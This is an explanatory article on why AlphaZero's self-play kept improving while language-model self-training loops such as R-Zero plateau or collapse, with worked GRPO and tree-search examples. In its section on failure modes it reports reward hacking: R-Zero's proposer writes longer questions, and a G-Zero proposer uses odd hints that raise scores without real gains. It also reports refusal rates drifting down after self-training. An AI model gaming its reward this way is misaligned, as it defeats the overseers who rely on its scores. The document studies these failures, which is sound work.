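# Self-improvement loops that stay stable: what AlphaZero's self-play had and what language-model self-training lacks

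## What a self-improvement loop is and the ways it can stop

A self-improvement loop trains a model on material that the model itself produced, then repeats the process with the updated model. Researchers pursue such loops because the usual alternative, paying people to write and grade training examples, is slow and expensive. A deeper reason, given in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026), is that human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve a model once it comes close to human ability in a field.

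The best-known success is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random play, was given only the rules, and trained for 700,000 steps on its own games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after about 300,000 steps. Language models have fared worse. In a loop called R-Zero, a language model writes mathematics problems and learns from its own answers. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a ten-round run, R-Zero peaked in round 3 and ended 11.57 percentage points below the model it had started from. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this type as fragile and quick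 to level off or collapse.

The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero began with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), whereas R-Zero began with a model that had already learned from a large body of text. R-Zero also trained for far fewer steps. Its originally reported gains cover three rounds, which *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) puts at 45 updates to the model that solves the problems, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in AlphaZero's run. The early decline of language-model loops is therefore more puzzling than the fact that they eventually stop improving.

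Self-improvement loops are much older than AlphaZero or language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM improved partly by playing against itself in the 1950s, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used self-play to bring his backgammon program TD-Gammon close to the best human players. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. In 2022, STaR brought the loop to language models by training a model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. By 2025, loops such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero had the model write the problems as well. The literature has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, though its search favoured recent work.

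### The three roles and one round

Liu and colleagues divide a loop into three roles. A proposer sets a problem, a solver attempts it and a verifier judges the attempt. One model can fill all three roles, or something outside the model can fill one of them. When AlphaZero plays chess, its opponent is the same network, the opponent's moves create the problems, and the rules of chess determine who won. R-Zero uses two copies of one language model as proposer and solver, and a vote among the solver's own answers as verifier. After the verdict, an update changes the model's weights. A chatbot that revises a draft is not a loop in this sense, because the draft may improve but the model stays the same.

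Self-improvement loops vary in how much outside help they get. Yang and colleagues require only that the process run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on earlier ones. They allow external verifiers and even teacher models. Chen and colleagues add that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, so a loop can only be as good as whatever serves as the verifier.

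One multiplication is enough to show a round. The proposer writes "17 × 24". The solver has a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and it draws eight answers from that policy. Suppose five of them are 408, which is correct, and three are 398. A calculator, acting as verifier, gives each 408 a reward of 1 and each 398 a reward of 0. The update then makes the working that led to 408 more probable and the working that led to 398 less so. Many loops do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the average of its group. In the notation of Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, answer g receives the advantage

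A_g = r_g − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G.

The average here is 5/8, or 0.625, so each correct answer gets +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. If all eight answers had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the solver would have learned nothing from the problem. The proposer therefore usually gets its own reward for problems of medium difficulty. In R-Zero, this reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, minus a penalty for repetition. For 17 × 24, the reward before the penalty is 0.375, out of a possible 0.5.

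R-Zero, however, has no calculator and treats the most common answer as correct. For the eight answers above, that answer is 408, so the rewards are the same as with a calculator. If five of the eight had been 398, the vote would have rewarded the error and penalised the correct answers, and the solver would have started the next round more likely to answer 398.

The solver here learns from scores on its own attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of a model that has already learned from general data. In its simplest form, which STaR uses, the model learns to reproduce chosen examples. Both reinforcement learning and this simple form of fine-tuning need an improvement step, which makes the training material better than the model's raw output. In the multiplication example, the calculator does this by filtering out wrong answers,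 so a solver that is right five times in eight still produces training examples that are all correct.

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because single-answer accuracy does not show how wide a range of answers the model can still reach. Suppose the solver finds the answer to a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is then 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If training reduces the 5% to zero, pass@1 on that problem drops by only 5 percentage points, while pass@16 drops by about 56. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports that pass@16 generally declined or levelled off during training with TTRL, a method that trains on majority votes.

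Entropy is a related measure of how spread out the model's choices are. It is zero when the model always gives the same output and one bit when it splits evenly between two. For language models, it is the average of −log π(token), where π(token) is the probability the policy gave to each piece of text it sampled. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that self-play lowers entropy, more slowly when the proposer stays frozen. Some decrease is appropriate, since a model that has learned multiplication should give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem every time. But GRPO learns from differences between answers, so it can't learn from a model whose eight answers are always identical, whether they are right or wrong.

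### Plateau, collapse, drift, reward hacking and cycling

A loop plateaus when further rounds bring no gain. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, test accuracy rose by 8.10 points between the first and sixth rounds, but only 0.52 of those points came in the last round. Gains resumed when the researchers supplied more data, which suggests that an exhausted data pool caused this plateau.

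Collapse is a sharp fall in performance or in the variety of output. An exploratory third round of *G-Zero* (2026), a loop for open-ended text, ended when the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs because the model's responses had become too short. *OCNR* includes milder cases, using "iteration-collapse" for any run whose early gains later reverse.

Drift is gradual movement away from the intended goal or from earlier abilities, often not reflected in the score the loop optimises. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training.

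Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, R-Zero's proposer began writing longer and longer questions, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that these were harder mainly because of their length and did not require deeper reasoning.

A loop cycles when it returns to behaviour or material it had left behind. R-Zero penalises repetition only within the current batch of questions, so its proposer can bring back question types from earlier rounds without penalty. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty fell during training while repetition across rounds rose.

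These five diagnoses can overlap. Plateau and collapse describe the shape of a curve, while reward hacking is a possible reason for that shape, so one run can show both. For example, *G-Zero* attributes its collapse in part to the proposer finding odd hints that changed the score without helping. Drift is the easiest to miss because it can continue while the main score is still rising.

### Skill before a round and skill after it

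A simple picture helps to tell a loop that has settled from one that is merely slow. Let a single number x stand for the model's skill, and suppose that skill after a round depends only on skill before it:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t).

We can plot f as a curve, with skill before a round on the horizontal axis and skill after it on the vertical. A round improves the model where the curve is above the diagonal and makes it worse where the curve is below. Where the curve crosses the diagonal, skill is the same before and after the round, so further rounds change nothing.

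Whether the loop stays at a crossing depends on the slope there. The function f(x) = 30 + 0.5x crosses the diagonal at 60. A model at 40 moves to 50, then 55, then 57.5, halving its distance from 60 each time, and a model accidentally pushed up to 64 falls back to 62, then 61. This crossing is stable, and from outside it looks like a plateau. The function f(x) = 1.5x − 30 also crosses at 60, but a model at 62 climbs to 63, then 64.5, while a model at 58 sinks to 57, then 55.5. This crossing is unstable, and the loop has to start above it to improve. In general, a crossing is stable when the slope is between −1 and 1. When the slope is below −1, the model cycles from one side of the crossing to the other, overshooting by more each round.

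Suppose a solver is trained on its own majority vote, and a question has two plausible answers. If the solver picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority will usually be right, and training will push its accuracy towards 100%. At 40%, the majority will usually be wrong, and training will push its accuracy towards zero. Accuracy therefore has an unstable equilibrium at 50% and stable ones at 0% and 100%. At 0%, the solver is always wrong, but its answers all agree, so it gets the full reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) calls this kind of equilibrium a "spurious self-consistent attractor". In its experiments, a strict gate on which problems entered the training data kept the loop stable under every reward the researchers tried, including one computed without the correct answers. None of the rewards kept the loop stable without the gate.

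R-Zero shows a limit of this picture. In the ten-round run, the average score rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round 3, then fell to 34.60 by round 10. If skill alone decided the next step, a model at 46 points could not improve on one occasion and decline on another, so something else must have changed. Li, Huang and colleagues point to one possible cause, a drop in the share of valid questions in the proposer's output from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. Worse questions would lower the whole curve f. This suggests that a loop's score is a poor guide to its next round unless one also watches the problems and the judge.

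For skill to improve without limit, the curve of f has to stay above the diagonal at every level of skill from the starting point upwards. If f is continuous and doesn't change between rounds, this condition is also sufficient, because skill can level off only where the curve meets the diagonal. No scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of problems solved, can meet the condition. An open-ended scale might, such as the Elo rating, which scores players by their results against each other. Even unlimited improvement can be very slow. Under f(x) = 1.1x, skill compounds. Under f(x) = x + 1/x, skill also has no ceiling, but it takes about 50 rounds to reach 10 and about 5,000 to reach 100, and anyone who measured a stretch of that growth would probably report a plateau. If f changes from round to round, a loop can gain every time and still be bounded, because gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never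 add up to more than 2.

### Running for ever, never getting worse, and improving for ever

Discussions of self-improvement often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Running forever is easy, since a loop at a stable crossing can keep producing, judging and updating for as long as someone pays for the computers. In *CoEvo* (2026), a loop for tracing the causes of industrial faults, the share of correct reasoning paths rose from 41.3% to 92.1% and levelled off in rounds 7 and 8, where the loop's stopping rule ended the run. More rounds were possible, but there was little sign that they would have improved the result.

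Ensuring that a model never gets worse is harder, though you can do it for any single score by keeping the old model until a new one beats it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rule like this, which Silver and colleagues dropped for AlphaZero. Such a rule prevents decline only on the score it checks, so the model can still drift in other ways, and it doesn't help produce a better model.

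A loop can also improve a great deal overall while getting worse at times. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. Over 15 generations, their success rate on held-out test problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The rise was not steady, because agents were selected on a separate benchmark that kept getting harder. A comparison run with a fixed benchmark reached only 32.0%. These results can't show that a loop would improve forever, and neither can AlphaZero's 700,000 steps, because every experiment ends. Showing that would require an argument for why f would stay above the diagonal at levels of skill nobody has measured yet.

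## How AlphaZero's training loop works

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that tests those suggestions by looking ahead. The search plays better than the network does alone, so each round trains the network to suggest the moves the search chose, and the next search starts from the better network. DeepMind first built this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes that program. AlphaZero uses almost the same loop for chess and shogi as well as Go.

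### The network's two outputs and the search

The network takes a board position and outputs a policy p, which gives a probability for every possible move, and an estimate v of the game's result. The estimate ranges from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. In chess, p has 4,672 entries, which cover the ways a piece could leave each square, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero. The network's weights are random before training, so both outputs are initially meaningless.

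The search is a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training and 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's. Each simulation is a walk down the tree from the current position. At every position on the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N_total is the number that have tried any move from this position. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant c. The bonus is largest for moves that have a high probability and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, and visits to other moves slowly raise it again. The search therefore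 starts with the moves the network rates as most probable and shifts towards those with the best results.

A simulation stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the network's move probabilities become the P values for the moves from there. The program then averages v into the Q of each move along the path to that position, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the simulation reaches checkmate or another finished game, the program uses the true result under the rules instead of v.

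Averaging helps because a neural network's errors are hard to predict. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that these errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which looks for the best line against the best replies and can pass the largest single error through to the choice of move.

### A worked example

Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three moves, A, B and C, and a search of 100 simulations visits them 20, 75 and 5 times. The selection rule can produce roughly this split if c is 1 and the moves' average results are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.30. The example holds those averages fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, but in a real search they change with every simulation.

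| Move | Network probability | Visits | Average result Q | Bonus | Q plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 10/21 = 0.286 | 0.486 |
| B | 0.3 | 75 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 10/76 = 0.039 | 0.489 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.167 | 0.467 |

The totals in the last column are nearly equal because the search always visits the move with the highest total, and each visit then lowers that move's total. B has the most visits because its results are good enough to keep its total close to the others even when its bonus is almost zero.

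Dividing the visits by 100 gives the search's policy, π, which is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. These three numbers are the training target for this position. The network gave A the highest probability, but after looking ahead, the search gives B the highest.

### The finished game and the update

The program plays a move chosen according to π, then searches again from the new position for the other side, using the same network. This continues until the game ends, when the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position s in the game, the program stores s, π and z, with z given from the perspective of the player to move.

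A training step draws a batch of stored positions, 4,096 of them in AlphaZero's case, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

Minimising the squared difference moves the network's estimate towards the actual result. If v was 0.3 and the player went on to win, this part of the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the update raises v. A single result is a noisy measure of a position, because a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. Over many games, v approaches the average result at the current standard of play.

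The sum over moves, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the example it is 1.12 before the update and would be 0.69 with a perfect match. The network computes a raw score for each move, then converts the scores to probabilities. The push on each raw score is π − p, which is −0.40 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.05 for C. B's score therefore rises, making B more probable, while the other two scores fall. One step closes only a small part of the gap because the same weights also determine the network's output for every other position in the batch.

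The last term discourages large weights, which reduces the risk that the network memorises its training games. For AlphaGo Zero, λ was 0.0001.

Suppose repeated updates eventually bring the network's move probabilities to exactly 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. If the search's averages were right, sampling moves from the network would have given an expected result of 0.285 before training (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.30) and would now give 0.3925, so the network has become stronger even without search.

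The next search of this position is also more efficient. With the new probabilities and the same averages, the selection rule would give about 94 of 100 visits to B, 5 to A and 1 to C. The 19 extra visits to B can examine the replies to it instead of confirming again that it is better than A. The network's outputs have also changed for positions deeper in the tree, so the search wastes fewer simulations there, and a more accurate v makes each simulation more informative.

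AlphaZero trains its move probabilities on the search's output whether the player won or lost, so even a lost game supplies a full set of improved move probabilities for every position in it. In the multiplication example of the previous section, the verdict determined which answers the model should repeat. In AlphaZero, the result of a game directly trains only v. The result affects move choices later, when the new v feeds into the Q values of the next search.

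The example also shows a weakness. C lost half its probability even though its average result was better than A's and slightly better than the network's expected result before training. The search had barely examined C, visiting it only five times, and would visit it about once in the next search.

### Noise, sampling, the buffer and the test match

Repeated often enough, this narrowing could shut out a good move for ever. A move with almost no probability gets almost no visits, so its training target stays near zero, whatever its real merit. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero counter this by adding random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the tree, the position where the program must actually choose a move. For AlphaGo Zero, the search uses

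P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a),

where η is a random set of probabilities, drawn afresh for each search from a Dirichlet distribution. The settings put most of the noise on a few moves at a time. If C had dropped to 0.01 and happened to receive 0.6 of the noise, its P would be about 0.16 for that search. That is enough for a proper test. If C turns out to be bad, its Q stays low and the search soon abandons it, at the cost of a few wasted visits that slightly contaminate the target. Silver and colleagues adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and this was the only search setting that differed between games.

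Root noise varies the moves the search considers, but the games also need variety, since a network that always played its top-ranked move against itself would produce nearly the same game every time. AlphaGo Zero therefore samples each of the first 30 moves of a game in proportion to its visits, so in the example it would play B 75% of the time, A 20% and C 5%. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

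Every AlphaZero self-play game begins from the same starting position, so reaching positions late in a long game takes a lot of computation. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes several later systems that start some games elsewhere. KataGo, an open-source Go program, starts these games either after a few random moves drawn from its policy or from a slightly altered position from an earlier game.

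Playing out games that are already decided wastes computing time, so the programs resign when the estimated result falls low enough. This is risky because the network's estimate then decides the result instead of the rules of the game. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end regardless, and used a threshold at which fewer than 5% of resignations would have given up a winnable game. In a later chess run, analysed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the program played out 20% of games and resigned the others when its expected score fell to 5% or less.

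Finished games go into a buffer, from which training draws positions at random. AlphaGo Zero's buffer held the most recent 500,000 games. Each round of self-play added 25,000, so training drew on about 20 rounds. Positions from a single game resemble one another and share one result, so a network trained on them in sequence would shift too far towards the latest game. Mixing recent games reduces this problem and keeps some positions that the newest network would no longer reach. But the buffer can't be too large, because old games contain targets from weaker searches.

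AlphaZero rarely needed to reuse its data. Its chess run trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions drawn from 44 million games, or about 65 positions per game. If each side makes 40 moves, a game contains 80 positions, so each position was probably used less than once on average.

After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. This margin guarded against luck, since a new network that was only equally strong would pass about 2% of the time, assuming the games were independent. But small improvements often failed too, because a 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 points on the Elo scale. When a new network failed, training still continued from its weights, while the previous best network kept producing the self-play games.

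Without this test, AlphaZero always plays with its latest network. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is the only difference between the two programs' self-play procedures. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so the test was evidently not essential in Go. The comparison doesn't isolate the test's effect, though, because AlphaZero had also trained on about four times as many games.

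KataGo, a later Go program, still tested new networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that its main run dedicated two GPUs to these tests and eventually used 24 others to generate games. The run also began training each new network at a third of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, to reduce instability in the early steps.

### The runs and their learning curves

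The table gives the two AlphaGo Zero runs from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and the three AlphaZero runs from the 2017 preprint. AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion.

| Run | Games of self-play | Simulations per move | Training steps | Duration | Benchmark opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
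| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 700,000 | about 3 days | passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 3.1 million | about 40 days | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after training |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 700,000 | 9 hours | passed Stockfish after 300,000 steps (4 hours) |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 700,000 | 12 hours | passed Elmo after 110,000 steps (under 2 hours) |
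| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 700,000 | 34 hours | passed AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps (8 hours) |

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, was a harder opponent. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8.

The AlphaZero paper appeared in *Science* in December 2018. According to Google DeepMind (2018), this version confirmed and updated the preliminary results. For chess, chess24 reports the same milestone and running time as the preprint. The Go run was new and much longer, and VentureBeat reports that it took 13 days.

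The training times look short because DeepMind used so much hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips, so generating the games for the 9-hour chess run would have taken a single chip about five years. Only 64 TPUs, of a newer generation, trained the network. Most of the hardware therefore ran the search and self-play that produced the improved training targets.

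AlphaGo Zero also improved steadily. Silver and colleagues report none of the oscillation or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The self-taught network remained worse at predicting professional moves (49.0% accuracy against 54.3%), so it had evidently not become strong only by rediscovering human habits. For example, at 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals often play, but it later switched to a new variation.

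The researchers chose when to stop each of these runs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* calls the million steps of its run arbitrary. The published Elo curves climb steeply early in training and then flatten.

Several features of the set-up could flatten AlphaZero's Elo curve before the method reaches its limit. The learning rate fell from 0.2 to 0.0002 in three drops, so late updates changed the network far less than early ones. In chess, strong players draw so often that differences between them look small on the Elo scale. The network's size was fixed throughout each run.

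After the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning, so at 2,130 points the network alone would have almost no chance. The searches during training took only about 0.4 seconds and presumably gave a smaller advantage. Even so, after 29 million games the search was probably still finding much better moves than the network could suggest alone. Further improvement was more likely limited by how much of a long search a network of fixed size can reproduce in a single evaluation.

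Ratings calculated only from games between related programs can be too high, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui to keep the scale realistic. The wins over Stockfish and Elmo also provide an outside check, because neither program came from AlphaZero's training loop.

### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules throughout its search to work out which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers, called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward, and a third produces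 p and v as before. The search uses only these predictions, except that MuZero still gets the legal moves in the actual position from the game.

Real games correct errors in MuZero's learned model. After each search, MuZero plays its chosen move in the actual game, under the true rules, and stores the result. The network is then trained to predict the search's probabilities, the rewards and the final result for sequences of moves that were actually played. If the learned model predicts a win from a losing line, the real games that follow that line end in defeat, and the update lowers the estimate. In board games, MuZero trained for 1 million steps with 800 simulations per move, and its buffer held the latest million games. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

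A learned model can still limit how much longer searches help. In Go, MuZero kept gaining strength with searches up to 100 times longer than those it had trained with. Across 57 Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, probably because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the search contributes to training, using the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They also found that networks trained with more simulations per move improved faster, although even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough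 for rapid progress. These experiments cover only one video game, but they test the improvement step directly.

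## Why self-play in board games keeps improving, and where it fails

AlphaZero's loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, an older method for finding the best way to act when the rules are known. Exact policy iteration never makes a player worse, but AlphaZero lacks that guarantee because its network makes errors and its opponent changes along with it. Whether AlphaZero improves depends on how large the errors are, where they occur and the kind of game.

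### The policy improvement theorem

Consider first a single player with no opponent, who moves between states and collects rewards. A reward that comes one step later counts only γ times as much, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let v_π(s) be the total reward the player can expect from state s under a policy π. Let Q_π(s, a) be the total if the player takes action a once and follows π after that. Now take a second policy, π′, that meets this condition in every state:

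Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s).

According to the policy improvement theorem, π′ is then at least as good as π from every state.

To see why, suppose the player uses π′ for one move and π afterwards. By the condition, this is at least as good as using π throughout. The condition also holds in whatever state the player faces next, so using π′ for a second move is at least as good as switching back to π. The same argument applies to the third move, the fourth and so on, until the player always uses π′.

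Exact policy iteration calculates Q_π without error and then picks the action with the highest Q_π in every state. That action is at least as good as π's own choice, so the theorem applies. If no action in any state beats π's own choice, π is already optimal. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies, and every round before the last finds a strictly better one, so the process must reach an optimal policy and stop. The curve f from the first section therefore stays above the diagonal until the two meet at the best possible skill.

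### How errors build up

Neural networks never get every value right. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the standard result on how much damage this can do. If no value estimate is ever off by more than ε, the player's loss compared with the best policy is eventually at most

2γε / (1 − γ)².

The formula has (1 − γ)² in it because errors build up both within a round and across rounds. Within a round, an estimate that is too high for one action and too low for another can lead the player to the wrong one, at a cost of up to 2γε. If this happens at every step, the total cost is up to 2γε/(1 − γ). Across rounds, part of the old loss carries over, so a loss of L before a round becomes at most

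γL + 2γε/(1 − γ)

after it. Plotted against L, this is a straight line with slope γ. The slope is less than 1, so the line has a stable crossing with the diagonal, and the loss at that crossing is the bound.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a player can collect at most 10, and the eventual loss is at most 1.8, or 18% of that. With γ = 0.99, a player can collect at most 100, but the bound on the loss is 198. No player can lose more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out, even though the errors are as small as before.

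Scherrer and Lesner show that the worst case can happen, using a corridor of numbered cells in which the player can either step towards cell 1 without penalty or stay put and take a penalty. Stepping is always right, and the player starts with perfect value estimates. In each round, errors of size ε in just two neighbouring cells make staying in one cell look as good as leaving it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a player who stays there loses up to 0.18 per step, a total of about 1.8. The next round corrects this mistake but makes the same one a cell further along. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes approximate policy iteration as stable but not convergent, since the policy can keep changing for ever while staying within a certain distance of the optimum. It adds that such bounds are often too pessimistic in practice.

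A player can do much better by keeping its old policies. Scherrer and Lesner prove that if the player cycles through all the policies found so far, using a different one for each move, its eventual loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.98 instead of 198. In the corridor, only one policy in the cycle would stay in any given cell, so the player would incur the penalty once and then walk on.

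These results don't apply directly to AlphaZero. They assume a fixed world, whereas in self-play the opponent is part of the world and changes with every update. They also require a discount below 1, but AlphaZero counts a win in 200 moves as much as a win in 20. Finally, ε is the largest error in any state. AlphaZero's training reduces the average error over positions that come up in its own games, which doesn't limit the error in positions that never come up.

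### When search fails to improve the policy

AlphaZero relies on its search to produce a better policy than the network's, but a short search can produce a worse one. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives an example with three moves. The network's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the moves' true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling moves from the network gives an average result of 0.2. A search that uses its two simulations on the two most probable moves plays one of them and gets 0. Training the network on this choice would make the only good move even less probable. AlphaZero's root noise sometimes brings the third move into the search, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it can also worsen a policy that was already optimal.

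Danihelka and colleagues fixed this by changing how the search chooses which moves to examine. For each move, their search draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the raw score the network gave that move. With Gumbel noise, the move with the highest total is a random draw from the network's policy. Given n simulations, the search examines the n moves with the highest totals. It then adds a bonus to each, larger for moves with better values, and plays the move that now has the highest total.

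If the values are correct, the search's moves are on average at least as good as the network's own. Without the bonus, the search would sample a move from the network's policy, and the bonus can only replace that move with one of higher value. In the example, the third move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time, so a bonus large enough to decide the choice raises the average result from 0.2 to 0.49.

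When there are more simulations than candidates, the search eliminates candidates in stages. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it divides 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. The Gumbel version also trains on a different target, which raises or lowers each move's raw score according to its value instead of using visit shares. Moves the search did not visit get the network's average value, so a lack of visits no longer counts against them.

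Danihelka and colleagues tested the repair, a Gumbel version of MuZero, on 9×9 Go, and gave every trained player 800 simulations per move in the test games. Standard MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, standard MuZero failed with four or fewer, and the Gumbel version needed only two. On full-size Go and chess, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version was at least as good as the original but not dramatically better. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move were therefore probably enough to avoid the problem in most positions.

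### What an opponent adds

Self-play in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, always supplies an opponent of the right strength, because the player faces a copy of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the value of an equal opponent using the Elo model, in which the probability P of winning depends on the difference in ratings. A small improvement changes P by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 against an equal opponent, but about 0.01 against an opponent 800 points weaker, where P is 0.99. The same improvement therefore has about 1/25 of the effect on P against the weaker opponent, which makes it harder to detect. A language model that writes its own problems, by contrast, needs a special reward to keep them at a useful difficulty.

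The game also gives the loop a fixed target. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a minimax solution, a way of playing that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. In chess and Go, this solution requires no randomness because both players can see the whole board. Once a player reaches it, no later version of that player can exploit it. Until then, the player has a weakness that some opponent could exploit, and self-play can find such weaknesses because the opponent is also learning to win.

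Self-play can produce wrong training targets even when the final result of every game is exact. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play in Connect Four with the known result of each position under perfect play. Standard AlphaZero sometimes reached a theoretically lost position and still won because its opponent missed the winning reply. This happened at a rate of 14.4%. These were valid wins under the rules, but training on them taught the network to value lost positions as wins. The error shrinks only if the opponent learns to find the winning replies.

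### Rock-paper-scissors and training against the past

Suppose a player learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Every version wins all its games against the one before, but after three rounds of training the player is back to always playing rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of game. In a transitive game, each player has a single rating and the higher rating wins, so beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents are cancelled out by losses to others, and no player is best. They prove that every game of this general type is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can keep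 changing strategy without improving.

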